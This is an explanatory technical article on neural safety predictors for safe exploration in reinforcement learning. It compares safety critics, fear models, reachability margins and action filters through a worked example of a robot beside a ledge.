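# Neural predictors of action safety in reinforcement learning, and the unsafe interactions needed to train them

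## Why an agent that learns by trial and error needs a judge of its actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and favouring those that lead to reward. It suits problems for which nobody can write down the right behaviour in advance, such as making a four-legged robot walk. Mistakes made during learning are harmless in a video game or simulator, but they can do serious damage on a real robot or in a chemical plant. Some researchers therefore train a second model, called a safety predictor, beside the agent. This model, usually a neural network, takes the agent's situation and a proposed action and estimates how unsafe the action is. A system can use the estimate to block a risky action, replace it, or penalise the agent for it.

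In most designs, a neural safety predictor learns what is unsafe from recorded failures, so failures must happen before it can be trained. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) raises this objection to neural safety predictors in general. How far the objection holds depends on the predictor's design and training.

### A robot near a ledge

For example, a small wheeled robot might carry parcels across a raised platform to a dock. One side of the platform ends in a drop. The shortest route takes ten steps and runs right beside the drop, while a detour through the middle takes twenty.

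The *state* is the information about the present that helps predict what happens next, here the robot's position and velocity. An *action* is the agent's choice at one time step, here a short burst of the motors forward, back, left or right. After each action the environment moves to a new state, partly by chance (a wheel may slip), and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step. The robot gets 1 for reaching the dock and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random with fixed probabilities. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, which ends when the robot reaches the dock, falls, or hits a time limit.

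The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the ten extra steps of the detour multiply its return by $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. If a fall ends the episode without a reward, the ledge route therefore has the higher expected return as long as the robot falls on fewer than about 40% of its crossings. An agent that learns perfectly from this reward will choose a route that wrecks the robot every third trip, because falls lower the return only through missed deliveries.

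Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, measured a milder case of this on a grid of 36 squares. One goal lay next to a row of error states (squares that end the episode in failure), another lay in a safer corner, and each move went astray with probability 0.21. The policy that maximised reward alone scored 0.46 on average, against 0.442 for the policy with the least risk, but it raised the probability of failure above the accepted limit of 0.13 for two more squares.

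Geibel and Wysotzki objected to the obvious fix, a large negative reward for falling, for two reasons. First, the designer still does not know how probable a fall is under the resulting policy, and so cannot keep that probability below a chosen limit. Second, they thought some harms should not be combined with benefits in a single sum. In a chemical plant, for example, the return represents the yield, and they thought it inappropriate to subtract a penalty from it for an explosion that could kill people.

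A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the two accounts apart. A Markov decision process is the set-up just described, on the condition that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds one or more cost signals, each with a bound. As Gu, Yang and colleagues, in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the problem, the agent maximises expected return among the policies whose expected costs stay within the bounds. The robot needs only one cost, the *failure signal*:

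$$c(s) = 1 \text{ if } s \text{ is a fall, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Because a fall ends the episode, the undiscounted costs of an episode add up to 1 if the robot fell and 0 if it did not. Geibel and Wysotzki prove that the expected value of this sum is therefore the probability of a fall. A bound of 0.01 on the expected cost means that the robot falls in at most one episode in a hundred on average.

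### A safe result and a safe way of reaching it

Training produces a sequence of policies, $\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$. A designer may care only that $\pi_N$, the finished one, is safe. *Safe exploration* is a stricter demand, and Anderson and colleagues define it by two conditions:

$$\pi_N = \arg\max_\pi R(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad P_{s \sim \pi_i}(s \in S_U) < \delta \ \text{ for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } N$$

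$S_U$ is the set of unsafe states and $\delta$ is a small bound. The last policy should earn the most reward, and every policy along the way should rarely enter an unsafe state. The count starts at 1 because Anderson and colleagues assume no initial knowledge of the environment, so even this strict definition leaves the robot's first drives unprotected.

Training can easily produce a safe final policy without safe exploration. Suppose the robot trains for 2,000 episodes and falls in 300 of them, all among the first 500. It then makes 1,000 test crossings by the detour without falling. The finished policy is safe by any reasonable standard, but testing it would not reveal the earlier falls. Those falls would be harmless in a simulator, but on a warehouse platform each one would require a repair and could injure people below.

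Part of the damage comes from exploration. An agent has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and a common method is to follow the current best guess most of the time and pick an action at random with some small probability. Suppose that probability is 10%, and that one of the robot's four actions (the burst to the right) sends it over when it is beside the ledge. Over ten steps beside the ledge, the chance of a fall is $1 - 0.975^{10}$, about 22%, even if the robot's best guess is right every time. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) points out that the random component of conventional exploration methods always leaves some chance of a fatal step.

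Forgetting is another source. Many agents store past steps in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it. Once the robot stops falling, uneventful steps gradually replace the falls in the buffer, and the network's estimates near the ledge can drift. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a toy problem, in which a player on a hill earns more the higher she stands but falls off if she goes too far. A deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the expected return of each action, quickly learned to stay on the hill. With further training, it came to always move towards the drop. A heavy penalty for falling does not prevent this, because the penalty disappears from the training data along with the falls.

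That was a toy problem and a mid-2010s algorithm, so newer systems may not forget at the same rate. Forgetting is still a concern, though. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, keep a separate buffer of unsafe samples for a simulated walking robot so that their safety predictor still recognizes old kinds of failure as new unsafe samples become rare.

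So something has to check each action before the motors carry it out, and the check has to cover more than whether the next state is a fall. Hans and colleagues call a state *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee avoiding disaster from there. The robot is in such a state when it is still on the platform but sliding towards the edge too fast for a burst to the left to stop it. In the gas turbine simulation they used, many states had acceptable current rewards but led inevitably to damage.

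### Three ways to judge an action

People can supply the knowledge in advance. If engineers know where the ledge is and how quickly the robot brakes, a program can work out whether a burst to the right leaves room to stop. Shielding, a technique that blocks actions which would break a safety specification, traditionally needs a complete model of the environment, as Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*. Less knowledge is sometimes enough. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) starts from a set of states known to be safe and a limit on how sharply safety can change between neighbouring states. Suppose the robot needs a grip of at least 0.5, has established a grip of at least 0.8 where it stands, and its designers know that grip falls by no more than 0.01 per centimetre. Every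 spot within 30 centimetres then has enough grip, so the robot can go there, measure again and extend the safe region. The proof uses the same reasoning, by induction, to show that with high probability every state the agent visits is safe. The guarantee no longer holds if safety changes more sharply than the limit allows, as it does at the edge of a sharp-edged puddle.

A neural safety predictor learns from recorded steps, without being given a map or a braking distance. Each record contains the state, the action and the failure signal that followed. Training adjusts the network until its output fits these records, and for states outside them, the network extrapolates from similar ones.

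A *learned dynamics model* is also trained, but it predicts the next state rather than a degree of danger. In Anderson and colleagues' own method, SPICE, a separate calculation then works out whether a proposed action can lead into the unsafe region. This requires someone to define the unsafe region as a condition on the state, such as "more than two metres to the right of the centre line".

Of these, the neural predictor requires the least prior knowledge, which is why Anderson and colleagues themselves call it "more broadly applicable" than methods built on prior knowledge of the dynamics. It can handle continuous states, and its designers don't need to know how the environment behaves or define danger. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, observe that anyone can see that a robot has fallen over or dropped an object, but a formal rule that captures all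 such states in advance is hard to write and may get in the way of learning. Lipton and colleagues require only that a catastrophe can be recognised after it happens. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) describes a method that trains navigation and walking policies using a single bit of safety information, which records whether an episode ended in failure.

The approach is about twenty years old. Geibel and Wysotzki had an agent learn the probability of ending in an error state for each state and action, and they used neural networks for this when they applied the method to a simulated chemical feed tank. In 2008 Hans and colleagues paired a learned "safety function" with a backup policy that returns the system to safe states, though they fitted the function by least squares, without a neural network. In 2016 Lipton and colleagues trained a "fear model", a network that predicts whether a catastrophe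 will occur within a set number of steps, and used its output to lower the agent's reward. In 2020 Srinivasan and colleagues trained a *safety critic*, which estimates the discounted probability of failure after an action, given the policy that acts afterwards, and used it to reject actions above a chosen level of risk. Researchers were still building such critics in late 2026. Ju and colleagues built one for a simulated quadruped, with labels from its own failed runs, and Ascari and colleagues built one for navigation in a small simulated city, with labels from hand-written rules.

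### The objection of 2022

Srinivasan and colleagues wrote, "Learning to be safe requires visiting unsafe states", but this was a first impression, and their method was meant to reduce the need for such visits. Anderson and colleagues criticized neural predictors of safety because they "can require numerous potentially-unsafe environment interactions for training" and "also suffer from approximation errors". They considered both a problem in real settings where safety is critical.

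The need for unsafe data and approximation error are separate problems. The first arises during training, because the robot must drive near the ledge, and probably over it, before the network has anything to learn from. The second arises when the predictor is in use. If the network puts the risk of a burst to the right at 2% when it is really 50%, the robot can go over the edge on an action the predictor rated safe. An overestimate keeps the robot away from safe ground. The two problems are connected, because the most direct way to correct the estimates beside the ledge is to collect more data there.

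The wording is also fairly cautious. Anderson and colleagues write "can require", which leaves room for a design that requires few such interactions, and they attach no figure to "numerous". Most importantly, they write "potentially-unsafe", which covers more than accidents. In the robot's training run, 2,000 episodes at an average of 20 steps each come to 40,000 steps. Suppose the predictor becomes reliable after the first 500 episodes. The 10,000 steps before that point are potentially unsafe, because the robot's owners had no reliable way to know beforehand how any of them would end. Of those steps, 300 ended in a fall. The other 9,700 did no harm, but the objection applies equally to them.

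The three numbers can change independently. Driving at half speed might halve the falls and double the steps. A very careful operator might reduce the falls to three and still need all 10,000 unvetted steps, so the objection would remain true as worded but be much weaker. Published work often reports only one of the three. Gu and colleagues list the amount of data needed for a safe policy among the field's basic questions, by which they mean total steps. Ascari and colleagues plot cumulative safety violations, which are failures. Neither figure shows how many steps an agent took before anyone had good reason to trust its predictor.

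## Choosing what the network should predict

The designers of a safety predictor have to decide what its numerical output represents. For a robot that could fall off an edge, it could be the chance of a fall on the next step, the chance of a fall at some later time, or the distance by which the robot will miss the edge. Each option needs different labels. Some labels are available after every step and others only after a fall, so the choice affects how many falls are needed for training.

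### One step ahead, or a fixed number

The simplest target is the cost of the next state, which the network predicts from the current state and action. The label is the cost the sensors measure one step later, so ordinary supervised learning is enough. Linear safety layers, which correct one action at a time, use this kind of prediction.

A one-step predictor can miss a fall that is already certain. Suppose the robot is 27 centimetres from the ledge and sliding towards it at 20 centimetres per step, and each burst to the left slows it by 5 centimetres per step. Even if it brakes at every step, it covers 15, 10 and 5 centimetres and goes over the ledge on the third step. But no action causes a fall on the next step, so a perfect one-step predictor gives every action a risk of zero. The robot is in what Hans and colleagues call a supercritical state. Ju and colleagues raise the same problem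 for walking robots, where a scuffed foot may cause a fall only several steps later.

A longer window helps. Lipton and colleagues call their fear model's window length the *fear radius*. When the agent fails in a recorded episode, the program puts the last states before the failure, up to the radius, into a danger buffer and the episode's earlier states into a safe buffer. Each training batch takes half its states from each buffer, labeled 1 for danger and 0 for safe. With a radius of 20, one failure therefore produces up to 20 positive labels. Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying catastrophes more often to the ordinary agent, but this brought no improvement, and they concluded that the wider danger zone seems to be necessary.

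The right radius depends on how quickly the agent can get out of danger. In the hill game, a radius of five steps was enough. In Cart-Pole, a standard test in which a cart must keep a pole upright, Lipton and colleagues first tried a short radius. The agent survived for millions of steps in some runs but failed many times in others. In the bad runs, the fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. In the better runs, its output was often between 0.1 and 0.5, which separated mildly dangerous states from hopeless ones. They settled on a radius of 20 steps.

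A radius can also be too long. The robot's route along the ledge takes ten steps, so with a radius of 20, every state of a failed crossing counts as dangerous, including the starting point. Lipton and colleagues prove that if the best policy visits the danger zone with probability at most $\epsilon$, and the agent subtracts up to $\lambda$ from its reward for danger, it loses at most $\lambda\epsilon$ of its average reward per step. A longer radius widens the zone, which makes such visits more likely and raises this limit. In the hill game, $\lambda$ was 40 and the reward per step was at most 1, so even a 1% chance of being in the zone allows a loss of 0.4 per step.

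The fear model's output is also a poor estimate of probability, because danger states make up half of every batch, however rare they are. If one state in a hundred belongs in the danger buffer, the model assigns a 50% risk to a state whose true risk is 1%. This matters little for a penalty that the designers scale by hand, but it would matter a lot for a rule that blocks every action above 10% risk.

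Ju and colleagues use a fixed window for their simulated quadruped, but give a danger label less weight the later the fall came. They multiply the weight by 0.95 for each step in between, so a fall 20 steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. They tested several windows and got the best compromise with 25 steps, or half a second. A window of 50 steps did worse, especially under strong pushes, because the longer prediction was harder to learn and made the system too cautious. However, their list of settings gives a window of 5 steps, so it is not clear which window their other experiments used.

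### The safety critic's equation

A fixed window ends abruptly. With a radius of 20, a fall 20 steps away counts in full and a fall 21 steps away counts for nothing. The safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues uses a discount instead. Let $T$ be the number of steps until the robot falls, with $T = \infty$ if it never does. The critic's target is the expected value of $\gamma^T$, given that the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards:

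$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^T \mid s, a, \pi\right]$$

The quantity $\gamma^T$ is 1 if the robot has already fallen, slightly less if it is about to fall, and 0 if it never falls. This $\gamma$ is separate from the discount factor for the reward.

To train a network on this target, it helps to break it into single steps. Write $I(s)$ for the 0-or-1 failure signal. There are two cases:

- If $I(s) = 1$, the failure has already happened. Then $T = 0$ and $Q^\pi(s,a) = 1$.
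- If $I(s) = 0$, one step passes. The robot arrives in a new state $s'$ and picks its next action $a'$ from $\pi$. There are now $T - 1$ steps left before the fall. Since $\gamma^T = \gamma \cdot \gamma^{T-1}$, and the expected value of $\gamma^{T-1}$ from here is $Q^\pi(s',a')$ by definition, the value is $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q^\pi(s',a')]$.

A single line covers both:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right]$$

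This is a *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of one state in terms of the value of the next. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) use the same equation in *Recovery RL* and note that it differs from the standard one by the factor $(1 - I(s))$, which removes everything after a fall because the episode ends there. With $\gamma = 1$, $Q^\pi$ would be the plain probability of a fall, which Geibel and Wysotzki used.

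The undiscounted risk, with $\gamma = 1$, would be more natural to predict, but it is harder to learn. Suppose the robot drives back and forth forever between two safe spots, A and B. With $\gamma = 1$, the equation requires only that A and B have the same risk, so 0.5 or 1 would satisfy it as well as the correct value, 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the risk at A must equal $0.9^2$ times itself, so both risks must be 0. More generally, when $\gamma$ is below 1, the update is a *contraction*, meaning that each full round of exact updates multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the estimates converge to a single answer.

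Training replaces the expected value with recorded steps. For each record of a state, an action, the next state and the next action, the program computes a target value $y$ and penalises the square of the network's distance from it:

$$y = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,\bar{Q}(s',a'), \qquad J(\psi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\hat{Q}_\psi(s,a) - y\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\psi$ is the network's adjustable numbers, and $\bar{Q}$ is the *target network*, a delayed copy of the same network. Without the copy, every adjustment would also shift the targets, which can make training unstable. The squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average of the targets. If the same burst beside the ledge leads to a fall in one record out of four but not in the other three, the targets are 0.9, 0, 0 and 0, and the network's prediction settles at 0.225.

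These updates gradually spread the risk of a fall back to earlier states. At first, only the fall itself has a reliable label. Once the network has learned a risk of 1 there and the copy has caught up, the state before it gets a target of 0.9, and later the state before that gets 0.81. The fear model doesn't need this gradual process, because the program labels the whole danger zone directly. The critic's advantage is that it can combine pieces of different episodes. If one recorded crossing reaches a patch of oil and another slides from that patch over the edge, the updates can carry the risk back along the first crossing, even though the first crossing ended safely.

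### How early the warning comes

On a path that surely ends in a fall, the risk $n$ steps before it is $\gamma^n$. A risk threshold of 0.2 therefore picks out every step for which $\gamma^n$ is above 0.2:

| Discount factor | Last step above 0.2 | First step below 0.2 | Steps with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $0.9^{15} \approx 0.206$ | $0.9^{16} \approx 0.185$ | the last 15 |
| 0.7 | $0.7^{4} \approx 0.240$ | $0.7^{5} \approx 0.168$ | the last 4 |

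So the discount factor acts as a soft version of the fear radius. Srinivasan and colleagues used 0.7 by default with a threshold of 0.1, which gives six steps of warning before a certain fall. On a system like Cart-Pole, where five moves were too few, the same discount factor with a threshold of 0.2 would probably warn too late.

The discount also changes what the threshold means. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a certain fall 15 steps away and a 23% chance of falling on the next step both have a value of about 0.2. Nor does a threshold of 0.1 guarantee that at most one trip in ten ends in a fall, because with $\gamma = 0.7$, a certain fall ten steps away has a value of only 0.028. The safety proof of Srinivasan and colleagues bounds this discounted quantity, so an owner who cares about the number of wrecked robots would need a different figure.

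### Whatever the robot does next

The critic's estimate depends on the policy that acts afterwards, so the same action in the same place can have very different values. Suppose the robot is beside the ledge and drives forward, which is harmless in itself. If the policy then steers away from the ledge and never returns, the risk is 0. Suppose instead that the policy picks one of the four actions at random at every step, that a burst to the right always causes a fall, and that the robot otherwise stays beside the ledge. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the average risk $v$ beside the ledge satisfies $v = 0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.9\,v$, so $v$ is about 0.69. Driving forward then has a risk of $0.9 \times 0.69$, or about 0.62, and a filter with a threshold of 0.2 would block it.

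This dependence creates a dilemma for Srinivasan and colleagues. To tell safe actions from unsafe ones, the critic needs varied data that include unsafe situations. Much of that variety comes from early in training, when the policy still often chooses unsafe actions, so even a safe action in those records often comes just before an unsafe one. Suppose half of the records of driving forward continue with a burst to the right and the other half with a retreat. The target for driving forward is 0 when the burst follows and $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ when the retreat follows, which averages to about 0.41. The filter would block a good action because of what an earlier policy did after it.

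The proposed remedy is to train the critic on recent episodes in which it already filters the agent's actions. The agent keeps a large buffer of varied experience for training the policy and a smaller one for training the critic. To fill the smaller buffer, it regularly runs a few episodes with the filter on. The filter blocks reckless actions that might otherwise follow a safe one, so the safe action's label reflects how the robot will behave in use. The agent also looks for actions whose estimated risk is just below the filter's threshold. Errors there are the most useful to find, because even a small one can change the filter's decision.

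In their implementation, however, they draw the next action for the target $y$ from the unfiltered policy, because early in training the critic predicted that most actions would fail, and the filter rejected too many safe ones. The critic therefore estimates the risk of an action as if the filter were switched off from the next step onwards, which is likely to be higher than the risk with the filter on. Sampling a fresh next action keeps bad actions from old policies out of the target, but not those from the current unfiltered policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues instead define the critic for the combined system, including the recovery policy that takes over in dangerous states.

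Fixed-window labels also depend on the policy that collected the data, and choosing a different next action in an equation cannot correct them afterwards. If a reckless policy drove the robot off the ledge, every state in the window is labeled dangerous, including those from which a careful policy would have escaped easily.

*Constrained policy optimization*, an algorithm that Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, uses this dependence on purpose. Its safety signal is the *constraint advantage*, the amount by which an action's expected future cost exceeds the average for the current policy in that state:

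$$A_C^\pi(s,a) = Q_C^\pi(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\left[Q_C^\pi(s,a')\right]$$

$Q_C^\pi$ is the expected discounted sum of future costs. When the cost is a failure signal that ends the episode, this is the same as the safety critic, so it needs the same labels, a cost for every recorded step. The algorithm estimates how much a policy change would raise or lower the total cost by averaging the advantage of the new policy's actions. It keeps each change small so that the estimate stays accurate.

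The advantage can mislead when it is used to judge a single action. The random policy beside the ledge has an average risk of 0.69. A burst to the right has a risk of 0.9 and an advantage of +0.21. Driving forward has a risk of 0.62 and an advantage of −0.07, so it counts as an improvement even though the robot will probably fall soon afterwards. The advantage can guide a gradual change of policy, but a filter that decides whether to allow the next action needs the absolute risk.

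### The worst margin along the path

The last target comes from control theory. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis* computes the states from which a system can be controlled to avoid failure indefinitely. It gives strong guarantees, but the standard calculation divides the state space into a grid. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) put its practical limit at about five continuous state variables, and a walking robot has many more. In *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) therefore adapted the calculation so that a neural network could learn the answer from experience.

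The method starts from a *safety margin* $g(s)$, a number that is positive in safe states and negative in failures. For the robot, this could be the distance to the edge in metres, with a minus sign once it is past the edge. The value of a state is the smallest margin along the future path, if the robot acts as well as possible:

$$V(s) = \max_{\text{actions}}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ g(s_t)$$

A positive value means that the robot can stay on the platform forever. Because the formula takes the minimum instead of a sum, no number of safe steps can make up for one fall. As before, the value can be written recursively. The worst margin from now on is the smaller of the current margin and the worst future margin, so $V(s) = \min\{g(s), \max_a V(s')\}$.

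This equation has the same trouble with safe loops as the undiscounted critic. If the robot moves back and forth between two spots with a margin of 1, any shared value up to 1 satisfies it, even −5. Fisac and colleagues solved the problem with a discount:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\left\{g(s),\ \max_a V(s')\right\}$$

Hsu and colleagues interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability $1-\gamma$ it stops immediately, and only the present margin counts. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true worst margin.

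A smaller $\gamma$ can make a dangerous state look safe. Suppose the robot is sliding and cannot recover, and its margins on successive steps are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, where the episode ends. The true value of every state is −0.1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the equation gives −0.08 for the step before the fall, −0.042 for the one before that and +0.012 for the first. The predictor would rate the first state as safe, three steps before a certain fall. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first state gets −0.088, which has the right sign. Hsu and colleagues derive a related equation for robots that have to reach a goal as well as avoid failure, and they prove that its errors are always on the cautious side. They note that the safety-only equation lacks this property. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026)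 proposes a discounted update that keeps the boundary between positive and negative values in the same place as in the undiscounted theory.

Unlike the safety critic, this target assumes the best possible behaviour afterwards, because the equation takes the maximum over the next actions. Data from a reckless policy therefore does not by itself make a cautious action look dangerous. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a stricter version that also assumes the worst possible disturbances, such as external pushes. *λ-Reachability* (2026) presents a version for a fixed policy in work on humanoid robots. This version drops the maximum, so, like the safety critic, it depends on the policy that acts afterwards.

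The optimistic assumption holds only if the system has a backup policy that can act that well. It also causes a data problem, which Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* with a robot arm that had to lift a bag without spilling it. Training usually follows the backup policy, which may never grasp the bag. The network then has few examples of the actions that the working robot will propose, so its estimates are poor for the actions the filter has to check. Srinivasan and colleagues had the opposite problem, too much reckless data. To get more of the missing examples, Nakamura and colleagues mix records from the backup policy and the robot's working policy.

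### What each label tells the network

| Target | Label | What a step far from failure adds | Assumed later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost after one step | Cost of the next state | A number if the cost is continuous, otherwise a 0 | None |
| Failure within $k$ steps | 0 or 1, known up to $k$ steps later | A 0 | The policy that produced the record |
| Discounted probability of failure | 0 or 1 at each step | A 0 | The policy that supplies the next action |
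| Constraint advantage | Cost at each step | A number if the cost is continuous, otherwise a 0 | The current policy |
| Worst margin | Signed margin at each step | The distance to failure | The best available policy, or a fixed one |

With a 0-or-1 signal, every label before the first fall is zero. A robot that has passed ten centimetres from the ledge forty times has the same forty zeros as one that has stayed in the middle of the platform, and a network that always outputs 0 fits them perfectly. A continuous margin distinguishes the two robots immediately. If the margin falls from 50 to 40 to 30 centimetres as the robot moves right, the network can extrapolate to the edge without the robot ever going over it. This is the clearest way the choice of target weakens Anderson and colleagues' objection, because the network can learn where failure lies from steps that all end safely.

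To supply the margin, though, someone must know that the edge is the danger and fit a sensor that measures the distance to it. Much of the appeal of neural predictors was that they didn't need such knowledge. Some failures also have no obvious measure. Nakamura and colleagues point out that a person can easily tell from a picture whether a bag has spilled, but would find it much harder to say for every frame how close it is to spilling. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose 0-or-1 costs for the same reason.

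The usual way to get a smooth margin from 0-or-1 labels is to train a classifier on safe and failed examples and use its output as the margin, but that output tends to jump at the boundary and stay flat elsewhere. Nakamura and colleagues showed this with a simulated car. With the classifier, all the sampled actions got similarly high safety values, so a filter had no basis for choosing between them. With a smooth margin, about half of them scored as less safe. They address this by penalising steep changes in the classifier's output during training, which requires no extra labels. On a real robot arm, their system completed the task safely in 80% of attempts, against 38% for an earlier type of filter that switches abruptly to a backup policy. In simulation, its corrections were 45% smoother.

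Those figures cover the whole system, including the mixed training data and a gentler filter, so they do not show how much the smooth margin contributed. Nakamura and colleagues also prove that, under a condition on the dynamics, the steepness of the value is at most a constant times the steepness of the margin. This upper bound guarantees that a smooth margin gives a smooth value, but the evidence that a sharp margin does harm comes from their experiments. The method still needs failed examples, because the classifier has to learn to tell a spilled bag from an intact one. It makes better use of each spill, but a true distance measurement could work without any.

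Even among 0-or-1 labels, the coverage of an episode can differ. Ju and colleagues compared their predictor, which has a label for every step, with SafeFall, a 2025 fall predictor for humanoid robots. SafeFall labels the early part of an episode as safe and the last tenth of a second before a fall as unsafe, and treats the stretch between as ambiguous. Ju and colleagues tested both on a simulated quadruped under random pushes:

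| | Ju and colleagues, flat ground | SafeFall, flat ground | Ju and colleagues, uneven ground | SafeFall, uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average warning before a fall (steps) | 30.0 | 12.1 | 24.8 | 16.8 |
| Accuracy | 61.6% | 62.0% | 58.0% | 54.8% |
| Unsafe episodes predicted as safe | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes predicted as unsafe | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |

The predictor with denser labels warned much earlier but raised more false alarms. On flat ground, at 50 steps per second, its warnings came about a third of a second sooner. But it also averaged five networks and gave extra weight to the most pessimistic ones, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement. The error rates are also hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy of 61.6%. If the predictor had misjudged only 8.0% of the unsafe episodes and 7.4% of the safe ones, its accuracy would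 have been above 90%. The difference in warning time is probably the more useful result.

Even with denser labels, training takes many environment steps. A distance reading shows where the edge is, but the robot still has to drive and brake many times before the network can predict whether it will stop in time. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of these methods, notes that estimating the reachability value well takes many samples, which are hard to collect safely when attempts are limited. A continuous margin can therefore greatly reduce the number of failures while the number of potentially unsafe interactions stays high.

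## Using the prediction to block or replace an action

Most systems use a risk estimate in one of four ways: they sample another action, shift the proposed action until the predictor rates it as safe, hand control to a second policy, or let the agent act and subtract the predicted risk from its training objective. The same predictor can work in all four, but its errors have different consequences in each.

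### Drawing again until an action passes

Many policies pick actions at random from a probability distribution, so the simplest filter just asks for another draw. The policy proposes an action, the safety critic estimates its risk, and the robot executes it if the risk is at or below the threshold $\epsilon$. Otherwise the policy draws again. In the filtered policy that Srinivasan and colleagues define, a rejected action has probability zero. An action that passes has its old probability divided by the total probability of all the actions that pass:

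$$\pi_{\text{filtered}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b\,:\,\hat{Q}(s,b) \le \epsilon} \pi(b \mid s)}$$

Suppose that beside the ledge the robot drives forward with probability 0.7 and picks each of its other three actions with probability 0.1. Only the burst to the right has a predicted risk above the threshold of 0.2. The filter removes that burst and scales up the other probabilities by the same factor, which preserves the robot's preferences among the remaining actions. Forward now has a probability of $0.7/0.9$, about 0.78, and left and back have about 0.11 each.

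If an agent has only four possible actions, a program can check them all. Most robots take continuous motor commands, so the program can check only a sample, and every action in the sample may fail. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) allows up to 100 draws. If they all fail, the agent executes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even though that risk is above the threshold. If each draw has a 1% chance of passing, all 100 fail with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

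Every draw might fail because the robot is in a supercritical state, where the least risky action is the best it can do. It might also happen because the critic overestimates every risk, as it did early in training for Srinivasan and colleagues, and then the choice depends on small differences between inflated estimates. In both cases, the threshold no longer limits the risk. An operator can spot the problem by logging how often all the draws fail. The critic is probably too pessimistic if this happens all over the platform, but if it happens only just before falls, the filter is probably intervening too late.

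The method of choosing among the passing actions can make the system more cautious than its threshold requires. In principle, the agent in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* executes the first action that passes, but in practice the program takes the one with the lowest risk. For the robot beside the ledge, 100 draws would almost certainly include a burst to the left. If that action has the lowest risk, the robot goes left every time, even though driving forward is under the threshold.

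### Moving to the nearest safe action

If a proposed burst is only slightly too strong, it makes more sense to weaken it than to draw a new one. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, designed a *safety layer* that calculates the smallest sufficient correction. It is meant for systems with a continuous safety signal, such as the temperature in a data centre or the distance to a wall, and it needs a prediction of that signal one step ahead:

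$$\bar{c}(s') \approx \bar{c}(s) + g(s; w)^\top a$$

Here $\bar{c}(s)$ is the current reading and $a$ is the action, written as a list of numbers. The neural network $g$, with adjustable weights $w$, takes only the state as input and outputs one slope for each component of the action. Each slope gives the effect of its component on the next reading. The prediction can therefore depend on the state in a complicated way, but in any one state it changes linearly with the action. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and measured readings over recorded steps.

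When the policy proposes an action $a_\pi$, the layer looks for the closest action whose predicted reading stays within a limit $C$:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - a_\pi \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar{c}(s) + g^\top a \le C$$

If the proposal already satisfies the limit, nothing changes. Otherwise the shortest way back runs straight against the slopes, so the answer has the form $a^* = a_\pi - k g$ for some number $k$. The corrected action should bring the predicted reading exactly to the limit, which means that $\bar{c}(s) + g^\top a_\pi - k\, g^\top g = C$. Solving for $k$, and setting it to zero when the proposal needs no correction, gives

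$$k = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g^\top a_\pi + \bar{c}(s) - C}{g^\top g}\right)$$

For example, suppose the current cost is 0.7, the slope is 0.4, the limit is 1 and the policy proposes an action of 1. The predicted cost is $0.7 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.1$, which is 0.1 above the limit. So $k = 0.1/0.4^2 = 0.625$, and the corrected action is $1 - 0.625 \times 0.4 = 0.75$. The predicted cost is then $0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.75 = 1$, which is at the limit.

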